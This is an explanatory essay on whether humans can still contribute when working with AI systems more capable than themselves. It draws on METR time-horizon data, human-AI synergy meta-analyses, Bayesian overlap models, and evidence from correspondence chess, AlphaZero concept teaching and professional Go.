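# Can Humans Meaningfully Work Alongside AI Systems Far More Capable Than Themselves?

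## What does it mean to work alongside a more capable system?

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence system both contribute to a single result, such as a diagnosis, a translation, a computer program or a research plan. The machine's contribution used to be narrow. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team built in the 1960s and 1970s, could infer the structure of molecules from laboratory readings as well as an expert chemist (King, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026), but it could do nothing else. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and work through problems in many subjects. Developers also turn these models into agents by connecting them to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and letting them pursue a task through many steps.

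When an AI system does a job better than the person working with it, what can that person still usefully do? The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave operators with the hardest parts of their job, and people who supervise AI agents now face a version of this problem. The answer depends on what "better" means and on what would make the person's part in the work meaningful.

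### Ways of being better

A system may be more capable only because it is faster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of tests by the Berkeley nonprofit METR, reports that agents typically work several times faster than skilled people on the tasks they complete successfully. A company can also run many copies at once, so this speed produces a large volume of work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Automatic monitors examined more than a billion of their decisions that month, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Nobody could redo all of this work, though a person with enough time could redo any one piece of it.

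A system can also be more capable because it is more accurate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading models passed the specialists within roughly a year. The models also have greater breadth. The questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and a single model answers all of them, while each specialist is expert in only one field. A panel with specialists from each field could still check such a system.

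Reasoning that a person cannot follow is harder to deal with. King lists keeping track of probabilities across very large sets of hypotheses as one of the superhuman abilities of present systems. A biologist can read the final number but cannot retrace the calculation, and more time or help from colleagues may not change that. King also thinks that scientists still have some advantages, including the tacit knowledge that experiments require and a sense of which questions are important rather than merely tractable. This is his judgement as a researcher who builds automated laboratories, and he offers no test result for it.

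The capability gap is how much better the AI is than the person at a given task, so it can change from task to task even when the person and the AI stay the same. Someone may face an enormous gap on one task and none on another an hour later.

### How capable systems are now

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks; Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's figure for that model as "at least" 16 hours. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model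 capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did much worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads", as Mint explains the term, means that a person gives Claude a broad instruction and keeps watch, and Claude can do most of the job from there. Anthropic compiled the figure itself, from Slack messages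 and other internal records, and found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

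A person can't tell from averages like these whether to trust a particular answer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. But METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. The outcome varied between attempts only on the remainder. Since all of these tasks took people a broadly similar time, how long a task took people was a poor guide to whether GPT-5 would fail it.

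Researchers call this uneven profile jagged. It shows up between kinds of work too. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models. They succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which looks modest given a benchmark horizon of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such in-house data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do, because benchmark tasks must be ones a machine can mark right or wrong, and real research is messier. METR concedes much of this, describing its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and saying that its horizons reflect what a newcomer with little context could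 do, not an experienced member of staff. The in-house and benchmark figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them is hard to interpret exactly, but it makes a week-long horizon a poor basis for giving an agent a week of someone's actual job.

### What a person can do and what a person can check

The size of the capability gap often matters less to a supervisor than whether they can tell good work from bad. Work is checkable if a person can establish that it is correct, even if they could not have produced it.

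Sometimes a person can both do a task and check the system's work on it. A bookkeeper who has a system total a month of invoices could have added them up herself, and she can check the total by adding them again or testing a sample. The system saves her time, and supervising it requires her attention but no skill she lacks.

In other cases she cannot do the work, or not within any sensible time, but can check it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to 8051. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, and the first twenty-two fail. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes half a minute with a pencil. (Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² will find the factors at once, so whether a task is harder to do than to check depends on the person.) For suitably chosen numbers of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method lets ordinary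 computers find the factors in a practical time, yet a laptop can multiply them back together instantly. The person can check such an answer without trusting the system or knowing how it found the factors. Much of the research on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them, is an attempt to make more work checkable.

Some tasks are too hard for a person either to do or to check. For example, a government might ask a system for a plan to rebuild its pensions over forty years and receive a design that no country has tried. Officials can check the arithmetic, the sources and the legality of each step, but when they have to decide, they may not be able to tell an excellent plan from a plausible bad one. They will find out whether the plan was good only decades later, if at all, because they can't see how the country would have fared under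 a different one.

This last kind of work is also where the evidence about AI is thinnest. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer automatically. Newsroom America relays the point that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. This suggests that the widest gaps between AI and humans will open first where checks exist, which may be reassuring. But METR's staff could tell that the models' evaluation designs were poor only because they were competent to judge them. If a system became better than the staff at designing evaluations, their low marks would no longer be good evidence of poor work.

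### Augmentation, synergy, deference and overreliance

Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy is a stricter standard: the human with AI does better than either the human alone or the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter condition as a comparison of errors. If L stands for the error that each party makes over a set of cases, the team meets it when

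L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

Many researchers use "complementarity" to mean that a human and an AI together outperform either one alone. The word is more useful as a name for what makes this possible in principle, which is that the human and the AI make mistakes on different cases.

A hypothetical example shows how hard synergy is to achieve. A doctor and a system each classify 100 skin lesions as harmless or dangerous. The doctor is wrong on 20 and the system on 10, including 4 that both get wrong. They disagree on 22 lesions, and the system is right about 16 of those and the doctor about 6. If the doctor always adopts the system's answer, she makes 10 errors instead of 20, which is augmentation without synergy. If she could always tell which of the two was right, only the 4 shared errors would remain. If she tossed a coin at each disagreement, she would expect 15 errors, 5 more than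 the system makes alone. To beat the system, she must make more good overrides than bad ones, even though she has 16 chances to make a bad one and only 6 to make a good one. If the system improved until it erred on only 2 lesions, she would have at most 2 chances to help and at least 18 to do harm. Synergy would still be possible, but it is unsurprising that simple combinations often do worse than the stronger partner, as Margondai and colleagues report from experiments mostly on older systems.

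Synergy is not enough to justify a team, either. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the condition is relative, so two poor judges satisfy it if they do slightly better together. It also leaves out how large the gain is and how much time and attention it takes. Nobody can compute synergy until the right answers are known, so it doesn't help a doctor who is deciding whether to override the system.

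Deference means adopting another's answer because they gave it, rather than because one has assessed the reasons for it. Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The doctor who always adopts the system's answer is deferring in all 100 cases and overrelying in the 10 where it is wrong. She could also overrely without deferring if she studied the system's reasons carefully and was convinced by a bad argument. Deference is not wrong in itself, and airline passengers are mostly right to defer to pilots.

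### Four tests of meaningful work

"Meaningful" might refer to satisfaction, or pay, or dignity. The sense that matters here is narrower and comes down to four tests.

A human contributes only if she makes the outcome better than it would have been had the system worked alone. A doctor who merely adopts every answer the system gives does not contribute, however much her own results improve. She could contribute by correcting the system's answers, supplying a fact about the patient that it lacked, or choosing what the treatment should aim for.

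To understand the work, a person must be able to explain it to someone it affects. Reading out the system's explanation shows little understanding if she cannot answer a follow-up question.

Authority is real power to change the work or stop it. A stop button gives little authority to a person who has four seconds to decide, doesn't have the information to know when to press it, or would lose her job for pressing it.

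The last test, responsibility, is whether others can fairly hold her accountable for the result. Laws and employers often determine who must answer for it, and researchers who study human-AI teams commonly assume that the human remains accountable for the final decision, but this doesn't settle whether that is fair. Philosophers since Aristotle have tied blame to control over an act and knowledge of what one was doing, so this test depends on the previous two but is not the same as either.

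A person can meet some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a system on a hospital ward recommends drug doses. The doctor on duty may change any dose, but she does not know how the system arrives at them, and her changes do harm about as often as good. She has authority without understanding or contribution, and although she signs every order, it would be hard to blame her for an error she could not have spotted. The pharmacist can explain each dose, but he sees the orders only after the nurses have given the drugs, too late to change them. The hospital director could not explain any of the doses, but she decided that the system should put avoiding side effects ahead of sending patients home early. The patients are better off for that decision, and she can reverse it and fairly be asked to defend it.

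## Does a human improve the result when the machine is better?

The hospital director contributed by choosing the system's goal. Most people who work with AI are in a position closer to the doctor's, where the system proposes an answer and they accept or change it. Researchers can measure whether those changes help by comparing scores on the same task for people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI.

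### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, including accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 separate results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

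g = J × (team average − comparison average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J is a number just below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. Compared with the better partner, teams had a pooled g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small effect by convention. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would put the team about 2.3 points behind the better partner. Compared with people working alone, teams did better, with a g of 0.64, which is a medium to large effect.

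For anyone working with a more capable system, the average result matters less than how results differed depending on whether the human or the AI was stronger. Teams outperformed both partners when the human was better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI by a larger margin when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People working with the stronger AI still did much better than they did alone (g = 0.74). A worker given such a system will see her own results improve and may reasonably conclude that the collaboration is working, even though her employer would get better results from the system alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how effective their existing systems are.

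In one of the pooled experiments, researchers gave people from the same population an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks, using the same interface each time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Suppose that people couldn't tell when the AI was right about the reviews and followed it in a random 78% of disagreements. They would still score about 69%, so good judgement isn't needed to explain the hotel result. Random choices between their own answers and the AI's can't explain the bird result, because mixing 81% and 73% accuracy that way can't produce 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

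The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the team did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the team did somewhat better (g = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work mixes insight with routine filling-in, and the partners can split the two. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

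The results varied greatly, and an estimated 98% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. The participants included doctors, students and online gig workers. Because GPT-4 only came out in March 2023, hardly any of these experiments could have used a model that strong. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither the human nor the AI could do without the other, because each study had to report a score for each working alone.

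Newer systems have shown the same pattern in at least some kinds of work. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that CriticGPT, a 2024 model for finding bugs in code, helped individual reviewers do better, but the human-AI team did no better than the model alone.

### How a weaker partner can help

A person can be worse than a machine overall and still have information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula that is usually right predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula even if she is a much worse predictor on ordinary nights.

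A weaker partner can also help by confirming an answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI who each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. In a population of a million, the AI would flag 700 ill people and 9,990 healthy ones, so a person it flagged would have a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, both would flag 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones, and a person flagged by both would have an 83.1% chance of being ill. Agreement from a less accurate doctor, who flagged 60% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, would still raise the chance to about 46%.

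Both examples depend on the partners making different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens with recent models. In July and August 2026, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items about supervising AI. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The researchers compared these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which was its maker's strongest model at the time.

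The results for Claude fall into the four cells below. Shi and colleagues report the two where only one side was right, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Humans right | Humans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude right** | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| **Claude wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% |

The top row adds up to Claude's accuracy, 65.3%, and the left column to the humans', 62.5%. Someone who could always tell which side was right would fail only where both were wrong, and would score 49.8 + 15.5 + 12.7 = 78.0%. No method that chooses between the two answers can score higher.

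The ceiling depends as much on how often the humans and Claude are wrong on the same items as on how accurate they are. If their errors had been statistically independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of items (0.375 × 0.347), and the ceiling would have been 87.0%. If the humans had kept the same 62.5% accuracy but been wrong every time Claude was, they could not have corrected any of Claude's errors, and the ceiling would have been 65.3%.

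A less accurate partner can be the more useful one. The human committees were less accurate overall than either Claude or Gemini, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Claude's errors than Gemini did. On one group of robot instructions, for example, humans correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Claude accepted, while Claude correctly refused only two that humans accepted. Claude did better on the safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that humans refused, while humans correctly accepted one that Claude refused.

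Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the 12.7% doesn't estimate what people could add to AI work in general. They rejected several tasks on which the model scored around 96%, where even a perfect chooser could have added only about 4 percentage points. The "human" was also a committee of three. On questions about different cultures, committees scored 71.0% while individual raters averaged 60.2%, so a lone supervisor would have less to offer.

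Some of the human advantage may come from the tests themselves. The researchers required answer keys to be only 90% accurate, so some items could have been misclassified. In the cultural questions, nearly every item had exactly one true option, although the instructions allowed several. Humans did well mainly where Claude had marked more than one option as true. Telling Claude to choose only one might have achieved much of that gain without a human.

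### Why so little of the gain appeared

The obvious way to combine human and AI judgment is to show people the AI's work. Shi and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, Claude offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each, and the rater chose. In the second, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

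Overall human accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. But people became more accurate where the model was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Claude got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong. Claude's help therefore shrank the share of items that only the human got right (the human-only cell in the table) from 12.7% to about 7%, and lowered the ceiling from 78% to about 72%. Raters' answers had become more like the model's, which made them less useful for correcting it.

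Part of the reason is that people accept wrong advice, but the second method also failed to pass on correct information in a form raters could use. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a set number of years after those of two other Danes. Gemini could find the right director by itself, but the three raters saw only its partial answers. Each started from a different partial answer and arrived at a different wrong director.

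These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted versions as separate recruitment rounds, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so differences between the people in each round may account for some of the fall. On two factual datasets, the assistants also lacked web search while the models they were compared with had it, so some of the advice was worse than those models' own answers. When the researchers looked at individual raters and gave each dataset equal weight, the fall was smaller, at 11 to 13 percentage points. Still, both methods produced a fall, with different models. A randomised version of the experiment would be worth running.

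Another approach keeps the human's and the model's answers separate and uses a rule to choose between them. The researchers tried rules that picked the more confident side, switched to the humans when the model's confidence was low, or estimated from past items which side was more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each, picked with hindsight, averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. Some rules did help. Pooled over all the test items, the best ones raised Claude's accuracy from 67.0% to about 68%, compared with a maximum possible 79.1%.

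The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to error. Given one item that Claude got right and one that it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%. The most worrying errors were the consistent ones. On 39 unsafe robot instructions, Claude gave the same wrong answer all five times while the humans were right, so a rule that took consistency as a sign of confidence kept Claude's answer. With Gemini, one of the fitted rules chose the model's answer every time and missed all 418 corrections that humans could have made.

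In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show that the condition on the doctor's overrides, that good ones must outnumber bad ones, applies to any team whose final answer changes only when the partners disagree, regardless of how the people in it think. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm can reduce the human corrections that synergy needs. They also found that synergy can survive some automation bias, as long as human and AI errors remain sufficiently different. So a human can still be useful when the capability gap is large, but the gap tends to weaken the human's habit of correcting the machine.

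### Good enough to help, not yet good enough to replace

Amin and colleagues model mathematically when a person and an AI together can outperform either alone. The person estimates an unknown quantity from her own information and the AI's answer. Each source has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher is better. Her precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and τ_0 is the precision of what anyone would assume before seeing evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that she already has.

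An ideal reasoner would discount the shared part, and could never do worse for having the AI's answer. The person in the model makes a common mistake called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they aren't. A doctor makes this mistake if she reads a scan, learns that an AI has read the same scan the same way, and feels doubly sure. Her expected squared error is

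1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Without the AI, her error would be 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI's error alone is 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). Comparing the three errors shows that the AI helps her once its ability passes one threshold, and does better without her once it passes another. Synergy is possible only between the two thresholds, so the first must be lower than the second. Chess is the usual example of a field that passed through this range.

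Setting τ_0 and τ_H to 1 shows how quickly overlap closes it:

| Overlap | AI starts to help when its precision exceeds | AI does better alone when its precision exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 80% | no range where the pair is best | 1.0 |

At 20% overlap, the person starts to make the result worse when the AI is three times as precise as she is. At 60%, this happens when the AI is only about a fifth more precise. With these numbers, at 75% overlap she no longer helps if the AI is more precise than she is at all.

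Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms collaboration if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But they hold their measure of the overlap between the person's information and the AI's fixed as the AI improves, so a stronger AI has more of what the person knows. Rearranging their formulas around the share of the person's information that the AI also has gives a more hopeful result. If that share stays below one half, the person improves on the AI however precise it becomes, even with the bias the model assumes, although the improvement shrinks towards nothing as the AI becomes far more precise than the person. The person stops contributing in this model when they no longer have enough information that the AI lacks, so a clinician who examines the patient at the bedside is in a stronger position than one who reads the same scan as the machine.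 The model covers only that one human bias, and nobody yet knows the real overlap in most fields; the researchers list measuring it as future work. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

A forecasting contest comes close to the high-overlap case. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft from February, asked people and language models to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Everyone worked from the same information, and nobody could look up the answers because the projects were still collecting money. Each ranking's score was its correlation with the final result, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Three investors with business degrees and a pool of 346 managers scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Gemini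 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.74. Combining its ranking with that of the best human lowered the score to 0.67.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and the researchers merged finished rankings, so they did not test what would happen if an investor and a model discussed a project. The result also depends on how the rankings are scored. The pooled managers ranked the projects poorly overall, especially the mediocre ones, but they were good at spotting the few that would raise the most. Their top five captured 85% of the money raised by the true top five, close to the best models' share.

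Csaszar and colleagues suggest that people may help more before and after the forecast, by framing the question, gathering information and acting on the answer, than by adding their own vote. In Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, the closest test of this division of labour is three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

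## What happened to human partners in chess and Go?

Chess players have worked with computers since the 1990s, first with programs about as strong as they were and later with programs that beat them almost every time. They publish their games, so chess has the longest record of how human partners fare as the machines improve. Go players began the same shift in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion.

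### Advanced chess and freestyle tournaments

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer during the game. He drew his first match under these rules 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

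In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. They used three ordinary computers and were good at deciding which positions their engines (programs that choose chess moves) should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than chess skill or computing power. But this was only one tournament, and it couldn't show how the amateurs' computers would have done alone.

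In the mid-2000s, a person could still be useful alongside a chess engine. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs tournaments in which players have days for each move and may use engines. In ICCF's *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, an undated article from around the mid-2000s, Simon Hradecky describes an opponent who trusted an engine called Fritz 8. Hradecky found a position that Fritz misjudged, steered the game towards it, and won when his opponent made the capture that Fritz recommended. Some other engines found the correct move, so a second program might have saved the game as well as a better player could. Human-computer teams also already had a mixed record. Hradecky mentions that the grandmaster Arno Nickel, with computer help, had recently played six engines by correspondence and lost overall.

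### Draws in correspondence chess

If people still added much to their engines' play, the better players should still win games. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives those of the 33rd.

| Final | Years | Drawn games |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
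| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Wins are now even rarer than the figure for the 33rd final suggests. Of its 136 games, 126 were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because one of the 17 players, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. His opponents in those ten games share the title. The other six players missed it only because they had already drawn with him. Tani doubts whether ICCF can find 17 qualified players who want to play in the 35th final. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

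The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won one game because his opponent made a clerical error in registering a move, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. By the column's count, the whole event had only one ordinary win, in a game between two other players.

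Edwards still thinks he had something to contribute. An engine searches possible continuations to a limited depth and can miss a plan that succeeds only later. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards describes a game from the final in which he hoped to make his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advance a pawn to b3. He believed he could then regroup his pieces for an overwhelming attack. It took him 37 moves of manoeuvring to get the pawn to b5. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

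Earlier in Edwards's career, such ideas won games. He once beat an opponent by choosing an endgame he had correctly judged to be winning, while the engines of the time recommended a line that led to a draw. He writes that engines based on neural networks have since changed everything, and that long manoeuvres in fixed structures may be people's main remaining hope. His best recent example, a game he failed to win, is evidence that he planned differently from an engine, but it doesn't show that he did better than one would have.

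Hradecky rejected the view that a player would do better to step aside and spend the money on more computing time. He assumed that an engine examines four moves in every position, so looking one half-move (a move by one side) further takes four times as long. At 1.2 million positions per second, reaching a depth of 17 half-moves takes about 4 hours, while reaching 20 takes more than ten days. He thought a good player was worth more than those last few half-moves. But this calculation holds the quality of the engine fixed. Engines have come to judge positions more accurately and waste less time on bad moves, so they have improved much faster than his calculation would suggest, without any help from the person using them.

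A machine that is better than people on average may not be better in every situation. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

### Why the draws don't settle it

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that a game played properly by both sides ought to be a draw. If he was right, a person could improve several of an engine's moves and still draw, because the opponent's play was already good enough. Two opponents could also make equally useful contributions that cancelled out. Since everyone in a world final may use engines, the results don't show whether a human-engine team plays better than an engine alone.

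A better test would match strong correspondence players and their engines against the same engines running alone, with equal hardware and computing time. It would need many games. If 98% were draws and the team won three-quarters of the rest, the team would average 0.505 points per game, compared with 0.5 in an equal match. That lead would take about 800 games, or roughly six world finals, to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Organisers could make wins more frequent by starting from unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does, with each side playing every position once as White and once as Black.

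Nickel organised a tournament that began in November 2025 to try a different remedy. Under a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. The system could distinguish between entrants more often, but it still compares only people who have engines. Few researchers have tried to measure what the person adds. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviewed 84 recent chess studies and found that only seven evaluated human-AI synergy.

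### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People who can no longer improve on a machine's moves might still learn from them. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

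AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of numbers for positions in the preferred line and the worse line. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most weights to zero and keep the concept simple. They reversed the inequality to find ideas about what a player should avoid.

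The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI agent that didn't know it and checked whether the agent improved faster at similar positions. To test whether it was new, they compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games and checked whether the concept contained information found only in AlphaZero's.

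In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn. AlphaZero instead moved the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This was slow and took pressure off the king, but it was the only way to keep White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught by example. The grandmasters tried to solve positions, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts.

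The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choices more often after the teaching than before, and their comments indicated that they understood its plans. But there were only four grandmasters and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, from easier positions in the second round, or from a general lesson such as "look for quiet moves away from the attack". A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help separate these explanations. The researchers also kept only concepts that another machine could learn from examples, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. At best, it shows that people who are already among the best in the world can learn some of what a superhuman system knows.

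### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory. The professionals also played more new moves, which may explain part of the improvement.

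A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the improvement, but two other findings make it likely. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite performance, describes a study in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type became available. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. The review also describes a natural experiment on Korean professionals doing military service. Those without access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. So studying with a program seems to have helped more than watching AlphaGo win.

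Better moves could still come from memory. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same moves as a superhuman program much more often since 2017, and suggests that they may be copying its moves. Copying could also explain some of the novelty, since a move can be new to human play without being the player's own idea. Since the researchers used a program to judge quality, a player who memorised a program's moves would score well without understanding them.

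A follow-up, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence of a deeper change. It measures tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one area affects several others. To estimate it, the researchers had the program KataGo predict who would control each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which areas' predictions changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network of dependencies, then summarised the network in a single number, its largest eigenvalue.

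After 2016, Go professionals left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors had, and came closer to the level of a superhuman program. But they didn't simply copy the programs' visible habits. For instance, the mix of programs tested played farther from the previous move than professionals did, while modern professionals played slightly closer to it than their predecessors.

However, the rise in tension began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo can't have started it. The researchers link its start to earlier, weaker programs such as *Crazy Stone*, but their only evidence is the timing. High tension alone isn't a sign of skill, since random moves produce even more of it for most of the game. People's error rates climbed through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter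 more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

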